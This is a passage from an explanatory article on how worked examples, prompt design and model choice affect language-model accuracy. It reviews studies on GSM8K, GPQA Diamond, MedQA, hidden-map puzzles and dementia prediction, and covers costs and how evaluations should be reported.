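where a is a token's weight and v is its value vector, a list of numbers holding the information that the head can take from that token.

The main attention maps show one head in the last layer for one randomly chosen GSM8K question. Others average the heads in every layer, and another set covers MATH. In all of them, the answer tokens attend less to the examples than to the question and the instruction. One example from DeepSeek-R1 received slightly more attention than the ordinary ones, but accuracy did not improve meaningfully. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignores the examples.

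Low weights don't prove that, partly because small weights can add up. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens of examples and each gets a weight of 0.0002, the examples together receive a fifth of the head's attention. The total is hard to judge by eye because the maps' colours follow a logarithmic scale, on which a weight of 0.0002 appears as 0.43 and one a hundred times larger as 0.74.

The formula also multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a token with a small weight and a long value vector can change the output more than a token with a large weight and a short one. Averaging the heads can also hide one head that attends closely to the examples.

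Information from the example can also reach the answer indirectly. Suppose the tokens of the printer question attend to the leaflet example in an early layer and encode the idea of adding the rates. The answer tokens then need to attend only to the question, so their attention map would show almost no attention to the example, even though it had shaped the answer.

Something similar does happen in other models. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples before a fixed question. The model's internal representations of the question's tokens shifted steadily as the number of examples increased.

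The noise test is better evidence than the maps because it changes the examples and measures the effect on the answers. It supports the narrower claim that the examples' content didn't make these models more accurate on these two tests.

### Cutting an example to its minimum

Another way to find out what an example supplies is to delete as much of it as possible. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, did this with a 1,749-character prompt that shows a model how to turn a request for a Python function into numbered requirements and a logical formula. Their program works like this:

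1. Cut the prompt into pieces.
2. Delete a piece and run the model on two test requests.
3. If both outputs still match the ones from the full prompt, and match again on a repeat run, keep the deletion. Otherwise, restore the piece.
4. Cut the remaining text into smaller pieces and continue until no single piece can go.

They ran this on six open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, at two temperatures each. On average, the program removed 65.3% of the characters. Mistral-Small-24B at temperature zero needed the most text, with only 38.4% removed, and Llama-3.3-70B needed the least, with 87.3% removed, which left about 29 tokens.

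The program most often kept the labels for requests and requirements, such as P1 and C1, and the requirements themselves. It deleted 73% of the notes on how one request relates to the next, but only 43% of the request labels, though these shares varied a lot from run to run. The parts it kept mostly set out the notation, a local convention that a model couldn't guess, while the explanatory prose was less necessary.

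Larger models could generally do without more of the prompt, as expected if they need less help. But a prompt shortened for one model didn't always work for others. At temperature zero, the prompt shortened for Qwen2.5-32B produced no valid output from any of the other five models. A model may be able to fill in what its own shortened prompt leaves out when other models can't.

The study measures whether outputs match, using one task and two test requests. It shows which parts of an example convey a format, but it does not test accuracy on hard reasoning.

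### Distraction as another cause

Examples must sometimes lower accuracy rather than just fail to raise it, because some results in earlier sections were clear losses. Mathstral's accuracy, for instance, dropped by about ten points with examples from the GSM8K training set.

They could do so by imposing an unfamiliar style, as Mathstral's results suggest, or by shortening the model's written reasoning, as they seem to have done for the distilled R1 models. Cheng and colleagues saw signs of shortening in Ministral-8B, which seemed to copy the simplified reasoning in its examples and so gained less from them.

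A third possibility is that extra text distracts models whatever it contains. That would explain why reasoning models produced shorter reasoning after a passage of Shakespeare, but not why the Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy with prompts full of "XXX". The Qwen2.5 models aren't reasoning models, though, so they had no long reasoning to cut short.

These causes can act together. In the invented case above, the examples fix only a few answers because they have little to add, and the number of right answers that go wrong depends on how much the examples distract the model. To separate the causes, a tester can also run the same examples scrambled and record response length. If accuracy falls with the real examples but not with the scrambled ones, the cause is probably the examples' content or style. If the responses also get shorter, the model is probably imitating short solutions.

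### Finding a hidden map

The clearest recent gains come from tasks with a hidden structure. In the experiment by Matsutani and colleagues, each puzzle has a map that the model never sees, such as a grid of 16 places, each named after a fruit. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruits in the order someone would pass them while wandering the map. It then shows a few pairs, such as "banana" and "mango", where the second fruit is two steps to the right of the first. The model must complete a new pair.

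Each example in this experiment is a solved puzzle with the same kind of map but the fruits in different places, so its answer is useless for the next puzzle. Accuracy rose with the number of examples for all nine models tested, even when the examples used maps of a different shape. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 examples, while guessing among the 16 fruits would score about 6%.

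Part of the gain comes from a shortcut. On the 16-place grid, each fruit belongs to one of eight possible pairs. The prompt shows six complete pairs and the first fruit of a seventh, which leaves three fruits as possible answers. A model that learns to pick an unused fruit therefore gets a third of the puzzles right without knowing the map.

To measure the shortcut, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the list of fruits in the question, which removes the information about the map. Small Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled list, so they were mostly using elimination. Shuffling clearly lowered accuracy for GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement but not all of it.

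The Qwen3 models did much worse when the examples had random answers, and also when they left out the list of fruits or the pairs. Random labels barely hurt accuracy for the models Min and colleagues tested. This difference fits the explanation well, because film reviews are familiar, whereas the fruit puzzles are new and the models had to learn from correct examples what to do with the list.

The models seem to work out the map even without examples. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal numbers which fruits are neighbours. It worked about equally well with no examples and with 32. They then measured how much more damage it did to erase the information the probe relied on than to erase the same amount of random information. The difference was larger when the prompt contained examples. The examples therefore seem to help the model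 use a map it had already built.

For the commercial models, Matsutani and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to low, and capped responses at 16 tokens. A reasoning model given more tokens to reason with might draw the grid itself and need fewer examples, but they didn't test this.

Examples also raised scores on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules, and on tests of web browsing and the board game Othello. The ARC-AGI scores are the share of cells the models got right, because the models rarely solved a whole puzzle. Copying the question's grid unchanged would score 51% on the first version of the test and 57% on the second, so the ARC-AGI gains are weak evidence that examples help models solve puzzles.

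### Predicting dementia

In a more practical case, *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on using a person's health record to estimate their risk of dementia within five years. Each record lists, on average, about 18 events and test results, with the person's age at each.

The results are reported as ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later developed dementia than to a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

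Suppose two people who developed dementia have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three who didn't have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs with one person from each group, the model orders five correctly and gets only 0.3 against 0.4 wrong, so its ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Zero-shot prompts gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.552, and adding a step-by-step instruction gave 0.563. With five fixed examples, each containing a record, reasoning and a final probability, the average was 0.648. GPT-5.4 wrote these examples, so they may have passed some of its medical judgement to the weaker models.

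The reasoning changed in ways that suggest what the examples supplied. Su and colleagues counted the topics in the working of Qwen3-8B:

| Mentioned in the working | Step-by-step instruction | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Results of cognitive tests | 70% | 99% |
| Neurological signs or delirium | 13% | 80% |
| A caution about unrelated illnesses | 1% | 40% |

Without examples, the model relied more on general signs of poor health, such as high blood pressure, and never gave a risk above 0.35. With examples, its estimates went as high as 0.85. The examples showed it which evidence counts and how to use the probability scale, information that the question didn't include.

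Even with this gain, the model is still wrong on about a third of the pairs. Only three of the people it gave a risk above 50% went on to develop dementia. The p-values are all below one in a million, but they come from repeating the test with the same five examples under different sampling settings, so they don't measure how well another five would work. Fine-tuning similar models on thousands of records labelled only with the outcomes gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.734.

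### Hundreds of examples

When models became able to read very long prompts, researchers began adding hundreds of examples instead of a handful. According to *AdapShot* (2026), a paper on making such prompts more efficient, Agarwal and colleagues did the first systematic study in 2024 and found substantial gains. A 2025 study by Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with more examples, especially on tasks with many possible labels.

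The explanation predicts a gain there. A few examples show the model everything it needs to know about the answers when there are only two labels, but they can't show each of dozens of categories even once, let alone the boundaries between them.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that accuracy could improve substantially when the prompt contained problems without solutions. A likely reason, discussed in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), is that the problems cue a kind of task from the model's training. Unsolved problems can't supply a hidden rule or an answer format, but they can indicate which of its existing skills the model should use.

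The same paper describes work in which explanations placed after the answers improved few-shot prompts. They can show which rule an ambiguous example follows, though they can't get the model to reason before it answers. This may be why steps after the answer didn't help LaMDA on GSM8K, whose problems have no hidden rule.

Results from long prompts of worked examples don't fit this explanation perfectly. Qwen3-14B did better on geometry with 128 examples than with 16, but it's unclear what information the extra examples would supply that a geometry problem lacks.

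### A model that doesn't write from left to right

LLaDA-8B, a recent diffusion language model, gained as much from examples as models of GPT-3's generation did. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, beginning with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. *LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) reports that LLaDA-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22.0% zero-shot to 70.0% with eight worked examples.

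Aman argues that LLaDA fills in numbers early and leaves words such as "therefore" until late, so it commits to results before it has laid out the reasoning. Examples give it a template to follow. This would be a strong case of examples supplying the habit of reasoning, but zero-shot responses were limited to 256 tokens and eight-shot responses to 512, so the gain may come partly from the longer limit. Qwen3-8B also lost many correct answers to a 256-token limit in Verma's experiment.

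Another of Aman's results suggests that the token limit is only part of the explanation. A program that made LLaDA fill in the blanks in a more logical order raised its zero-shot score to 60.7%, still with 256 tokens, so many of the solutions fit within the shorter limit. With eight examples, the program didn't raise the score, which supports the idea that the examples had already corrected the order.

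The gain also seems specific to simple problems. On MATH, LLaDA scored 23.6% zero-shot on a sample of 500 problems and about 27% with eight examples. Aman doesn't report a zero-shot run on GSM8K with 512 tokens, which would show how much of the 48-point gain comes from the examples.

### When written reasoning hurts

Examples are essential when the model must infer a hidden rule from them, but asking it to reason about them in writing can lower accuracy. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of such questions, including grid puzzles, translation into invented languages and operations on lists of numbers. Each question came with 2 to 14 examples showing only inputs and outputs. On average, the models scored 5.1 points higher when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. On the two sets where the researchers varied the number of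 examples, the gap widened as they added more.

An invented case shows how this can happen. The examples turn [3, 8, 5] into [8, 5] and [7, 1, 4] into [1, 4], so the rule is to drop the first number. A model that generalizes too quickly from the first example might write that the rule is to drop the smallest number, and then turn [6, 2, 9] into [6, 9] instead of [2, 9]. If it had answered directly, without stating a rule, it might have applied the pattern correctly.

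One of two explanations Zheng and colleagues tested is that the written reasoning puts too much text between the examples and the answer. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a large number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. Placing the model's reasoning before the examples improved accuracy, though it stayed below that of direct answers.

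There is stronger evidence for the other explanation, that models state the wrong rule. On two of the nine datasets, models were worse at finding a rule than at applying one they were given. On MiniSCAN, a set of translations into an invented language, they both found and applied the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time, yet 16.7% of their answers after written reasoning were correct. Some of those correct answers must have followed a wrong rule, so the models were also picking up the pattern without putting it into words. On two of the datasets, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after real reasoning.

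Early reasoning models did no better. The table shows average accuracy on three of the sets:

| Model | How it answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Directly | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | After long reasoning | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Directly | 26.5% |
| o1-mini | After long reasoning | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | After long reasoning | 13.5% |

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, and R1's long reasoning made no real difference here. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and later ones may be much better at finding rules.

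Su and colleagues found a related effect when they fine-tuned models to predict dementia. Qwen2.5-7B reached a ROC-AUC of 0.738 when trained to write an explanation before its prediction and 0.814 when trained to write the same explanation after it.

The advice to let a model reason before it answers therefore needs an exception. When a model must infer a rule from examples, a tester should also run a prompt that asks for the answer directly, if the model can answer without reasoning. On the fruit puzzles, switching reasoning off lowered accuracy for some models and maps, so neither prompt is a safe default for this kind of task.

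## Comparing a better prompt with a better model

Comparing how much a better prompt and a stronger model each improve accuracy requires results from the same test. GPQA Diamond suits this well because testers have run it on most major models since 2023, and prompt researchers have used it too.

### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2026

| OpenAI model | Released | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36% |
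| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 49% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% |

*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a blog post, collects the first six scores from Epoch AI's runs. The last is the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose by 60 percentage points, or about 119 more correct answers out of 198 questions. Nearly half of that gain came between GPT-4o and o1, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

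Better prompts have improved accuracy much less than better models have. In the Wharton group's tests on the same questions, a step-by-step instruction raised the accuracy of reasoning models by only about 3 points. Other models gained more, but only compared with a prompt that forbade reasoning.

Vals AI ran *GPQA Diamond* with both a zero-shot prompt and a prompt with five worked examples, but its table of 138 models gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show the effect of the examples. That score seems to be the average of the two results, since GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.20% would be 188.5 correct answers out of 198.

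### When a test runs out of room

A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't tell them apart. Vals AI stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models for this reason. The top ten models in its table score between 93.2% and 95.5%, a difference of four or five questions.

On a saturated benchmark, a better prompt looks as good as a better model because only a few points are left to gain. The stronger model may still be far better on harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The record has since passed 50%.

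It is also hard to predict where scores will level off. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a curve to the record scores on GPQA Diamond up to December 2025 and estimated a ceiling of 92%. The best models now score four points higher.

Prompting methods that helped weak models can fail to help stronger ones for the same reason. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. An earlier study found gains from debate with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When *Detection Without Correction* (2026) repeated the method on 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 91.3% to 90.7% and GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 93.3%.

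A saturated test can still yield information if testers read the answers as well as scoring them. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a judge model compared pairs of correct solutions by different models. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how each model would do on harder questions, and the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. But the method underestimated the first reasoning models when the researchers calibrated it on models from late 2024.

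### Medprompt and o1-preview

Medprompt is the best-known case of a prompting method that beat specialised models. Microsoft researchers introduced it in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), where GPT-4 answered multiple-choice medical questions. It has three parts:

1. Similarity selection chooses the examples for each question.
2. Each example includes reasoning that GPT-4 wrote in advance. The researchers dropped any example in which GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong answer. GPT-4's explanations were more detailed than those of human experts and worked better as examples.
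3. The model takes a vote over several answers, with the options in a different order each time, because models slightly favour certain positions in the list.

Majority voting makes a model more reliable on questions it usually answers correctly, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is correct 84% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, the majority is right 16% of the time.

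With Medprompt, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised system on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and became the first model to score above 90% on it.

A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared those results with the performance of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It also used the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended.

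| Model and prompt | MedQA | Japanese exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 78.9% | not given |
| GPT-4, five examples | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| o1-preview, question only | 96.0% | 98.2% |

Five ordinary examples added 2.5 points on MedQA, and the full Medprompt method added another 8.8. Some of the second gain may be due to the model, since the Medprompt score comes from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. o1-preview, with no examples and no voting, cut the error rate from Medprompt's 9.8% to 4.0%. On the Japanese exam, GPT-4o without examples matched GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

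Medprompt still won in places. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8% on the clinical knowledge questions from MMLU, against 93.6% for o1-preview.

Nori and colleagues also tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, running each prompt three times. Adding five examples significantly lowered its MedQA accuracy. Across all the tests, examples had inconsistent effects and lowered accuracy on average. A more detailed task description helped a little. Voting and telling the model to reason for longer both helped on every test. Most of the parts that still helped gave the model more computation.

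MedQA may now be saturated too. Some of its questions have wrong answer keys or missing information, so Nori and colleagues suspect that 96% is close to the highest possible score.

### Which models gain most from a better prompt

*STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports figures that seem to show that weaker models gain more from prompting, as is often said. In its method, a model reads three unsolved questions from a task, writes a strategy for each, and combines the strategies into one instruction for the whole task. The paper compares this method with a short task description and a step-by-step instruction on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

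| Model | Baseline | Gain with GPT-4o's instructions | Gain with its own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% | +5.3 | +6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | +4.0 | +3.5 |

When GPT-4o wrote the instructions, the gain fell steadily as the Llama models got larger. When each model wrote its own, the mid-sized model gained the most, probably because the smallest one wrote poor instructions. With 25 questions per task, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between the larger models' gains could be due to chance.

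Model size mattered more than the instructions. With GPT-4o's instructions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 69.9%, still 12 points below the 70B model without them. On a second set of 24 tasks, raising the reasoning effort of the reasoning model o3-mini from low to high increased its score from 78.3% to 85.0%, while the new instructions changed its score by between −1.4 and +0.1 points.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between how much weak and strong models gain from better prompts. The study started with the prompts from HELM, a public ranking of models, which in this case did not ask for reasoning. It compared them with four alternatives, two of which searched for good examples automatically. Averaged over seven tests, the best prompt for each model added 12.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.3 for o3-mini.

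The new prompts also changed the models' ranking on five of the seven tests. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's prompt, but GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each model had its best prompt.

Their GPQA results show where the gains came from. The test used 446 questions, nearly the whole main set. The last column shows the results when the prompt also includes up to three examples that a search program chose.

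| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0% | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 52.5% | 49.3% |
| o3-mini | 57.6% | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.4% | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Average | 48.0% | 57.6% | 57.3% |

The step-by-step prompt raised scores by 9.5 points on average, and adding examples then lowered them by 0.2. Not all of the first gain came from reasoning. For o3-mini, which reasons anyway, the new template raised the score by 9 points without asking for steps. This suggests a fault in how the original prompt handled the answer.

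Aali and colleagues capped responses at under 200 tokens, which is very short for hard questions and may have held down all the scores. They also state that they kept the test questions out of the search for examples, but the search used 448 of GPQA's 546 questions for practice, so the practice and test sets must share at least 348. Any help from this overlap would have favoured the examples, which makes their average loss more convincing.

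### Scoring arguments and judging search results

On some tasks, a better prompt helps more than a better model. *ArguAgent* (Kleiman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores short written arguments about whether all objects change shape when they collide. Researchers wrote 200 responses in the style of middle-school students, and human scorers rated each from 0 to 4. The paper measures how well the system agrees with the human scorers using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

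| Prompt | Model | Agreement with human scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the levels only | GPT-4o-mini | 0.531 |
| Definitions plus detailed scoring rules | GPT-4o-mini | 0.686 |
| Definitions plus detailed scoring rules | GPT-5.1 | 0.687 |
| Definitions plus detailed scoring rules | GPT-5.2 | 0.708 |

The new prompt accounted for 0.155 of the total improvement of 0.177, and the better model for 0.022. Kleiman and colleagues report these shares as 89% and 11%, although their figures give 88% and 12%.

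How much of the 0.177 gain is credited to the prompt and how much to the model depends on which one is changed first. The paper reports a score for the weak prompt only with GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-5.2 had scored 0.65 with the weak prompt, for example, upgrading the model first would have accounted for 0.119 of the gain, or 67%, and the better prompt for the rest.

Still, it makes sense that the prompt matters here, because the human scorers had agreed on rules that nobody could infer from the definitions. For instance, a student who restates a claim at greater length gets no credit for reasoning. Giving credit for such restatements was GPT-4o-mini's most common mistake until the prompt included the rule. As the previous section showed, a prompt can supply local conventions like these, but a stronger model can't work them out from the student's answer. A stronger model also has little room to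 do better once it knows the rules, because the human scorers gave identical scores only 74% of the time in a reliability trial.

In a similar task, the model mattered more than the prompt. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, had models rate from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. They measured agreement with human judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 2023 data, GPT-4o scored 0.308, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.233 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.187. A simpler prompt lowered the 8B model's score only to 0.173, and on the 2020 data the simpler prompt did slightly better.

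Both prompts defined the four ratings in nearly the same words. They differed mainly in that only one told the model to consider the searcher's intent and the passage's trustworthiness. Farzi and Dietz compared the prompts on only one model, so a larger model might have responded differently.

Hard reasoning tests are closer to the second case, because a contest problem already states all its rules.

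### Converting points into training compute

A five-point gain in accuracy means something different at 60% than at 90%. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common scale for such gains, called compute-equivalent gain. It is how much more training computation a model would need to improve by the same amount without the new prompt.

To calculate it, first find s, the number of points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds. If a prompt adds g points, it is worth g/s such increases, so

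> compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g / s)

This example uses the Llama results above and assumes that the three models trained on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to the number of weights. Going from 8 to 70 billion weights is a factor of 8.75, or 0.94 tenfold increases, and accuracy rose by 20.1 points, so s = 20.1 / 0.94 = 21.3. GPT-4o's instructions raised the 8B model's accuracy by 7.9 points, equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 10^(7.9 / 21.3), or about 2.3.

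The next model up from 70B has 405 billion weights, which is 5.8 times as many, or 0.76 tenfold increases. Moving to it added 2.95 points, so s is 3.9 points per tenfold increase. The instructions added 5.3 points to the 70B model, equivalent to 10^(5.3 / 3.9), or about 24 times the compute. The 70B model gained fewer points from the instructions than the smaller model did, yet its gain converts to a compute multiple ten times as large.

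The second figure is unreliable because accuracy was levelling off. If the 405B model's true advantage were 6 points and chance had hidden part of it, the result would be about 5 times instead of 24. As scores approach a test's ceiling, s approaches zero, and answering one more question correctly can look equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

A weak baseline inflates the figure as well, since g includes any gain from fixing flaws in the original prompt. The scale also assumes that developers improve models only by spending more on the same kind of training. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 involved a new kind of training, so it doesn't fit easily on this scale.

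### What each option costs

API providers charge per token, usually several times more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Examples are therefore cheap compared with extra reasoning. The table estimates what four changes would cost someone using Claude Opus 4.5 without its reasoning mode. In Vals AI's runs, that setup scored 79.6% on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI lists the model's price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

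| Change | Extra cost per question | Effect on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples of 250 tokens each | 1 cent | Near zero on average in tests of other models |
| Two more answers and a vote | 2 to 10 cents | 0 to 2 points in tests of other models |
| Reasoning mode on | 21 cents | +6.3 points |
| Switch to Gemini 3.8 Flash | At most 2 cents | +14.9 points |

Reasoning mode raised average token use from about 2,000 to 10,500 per question, and response time from 14 seconds to over two minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 8,400 tokens per question, but its output tokens cost less than a sixth as much. A user who wants to stay with the same developer could move to Claude Opus 5, which has the same price per token as Opus 4.5. It used half as many tokens as Opus 4.5 with reasoning and scored 7.6 points higher.

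The ranges for voting are wide because Vals AI doesn't separate the tokens a model reads from those it writes. The figure for the effect of voting comes from Wang and colleagues' tests of small reasoning models, with three answers per question.

Stronger models used to cost more. In 2024, Nori and colleagues estimated the cost of running all 1,273 MedQA questions. GPT-4o reached 88% accuracy for about $5 with a few examples, and 92% for about $50 with Medprompt, a more elaborate prompting method. o1-preview with five answers per question reached 96% for about $500. But o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt at a lower cost, so Medprompt was already poor value on the older model.

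Someone also has to collect and check the solved problems used as examples. In the study by Aali and colleagues, the automatic search cost less than $10, and the prompts it produced added about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens to every question. The step-by-step prompt added 164 tokens and averaged 66.2% across their tests, compared with 66.3% for the prompts from the search.

Some users can't switch to a stronger model, either because they have to run a small one on their own computers for privacy or because they already use the best one. Their remaining options are better instructions, more reasoning and voting, which are most likely to help small models.

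### Measuring what a model can do

A poor set-up can hide most of a model's ability. *The Metanym Game* (2026) ran GPQA Diamond with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of the 198 questions right, or 41%, because the limit cut off many answers and the scoring program could not read 103 of them. Rerunning those 103 raised the total to 160, or 81%. Vals AI scored the same model at 95%, which is 54 points above the first result. That gap is almost as large as the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

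Less obvious settings also affect scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% at its standard reasoning effort and 92.0% at its highest. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI could not determine the cause because developers often publish scores without the prompt and temperature.

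These errors are most serious in safety tests, which developers and governments use to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, for example because it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One bad prompt or a short token limit can give a dangerous model a low score and make it appear safe. People who want to misuse the model will try more than one prompt, so testers should try several too. They should also use the highest reasoning effort, allow long responses, and treat the best result, confirmed on fresh questions, as the estimate of what the model can do.

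Someone trying to show that a prompting method works runs the opposite risk of using a baseline that is too low. For example, o3-mini gained 9 points from a change of template.

For either purpose, a report should state:

- the exact model version, its reasoning effort, the temperature and the token limit
- the full text of every prompt, including the number of prompts tried and the source of any examples
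- the share of answers that the scoring program could not read, for each prompt
- the number of questions that only one of the two prompts got right
- the cost per question
- the score of a stronger model with a plain prompt on the same questions

This is an invented example. Model A answered each GPQA Diamond question once, at high reasoning effort with a limit of 32,000 tokens and temperature 1. It got 168 right (84.8%) with the plain prompt and 170 right (85.9%) with eight similar examples from a separate set of questions, which cost 1 cent more per question. It got nine questions right only with the examples and seven only without them. The scoring program parsed every answer, and the testers tried no other prompts. Model B got 185 right (93.4%) with the plain prompt and cost 2 cents more per question than Model A. The two-question gain from the examples could easily be chance, but the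 17-question gain from Model B is too large for that.
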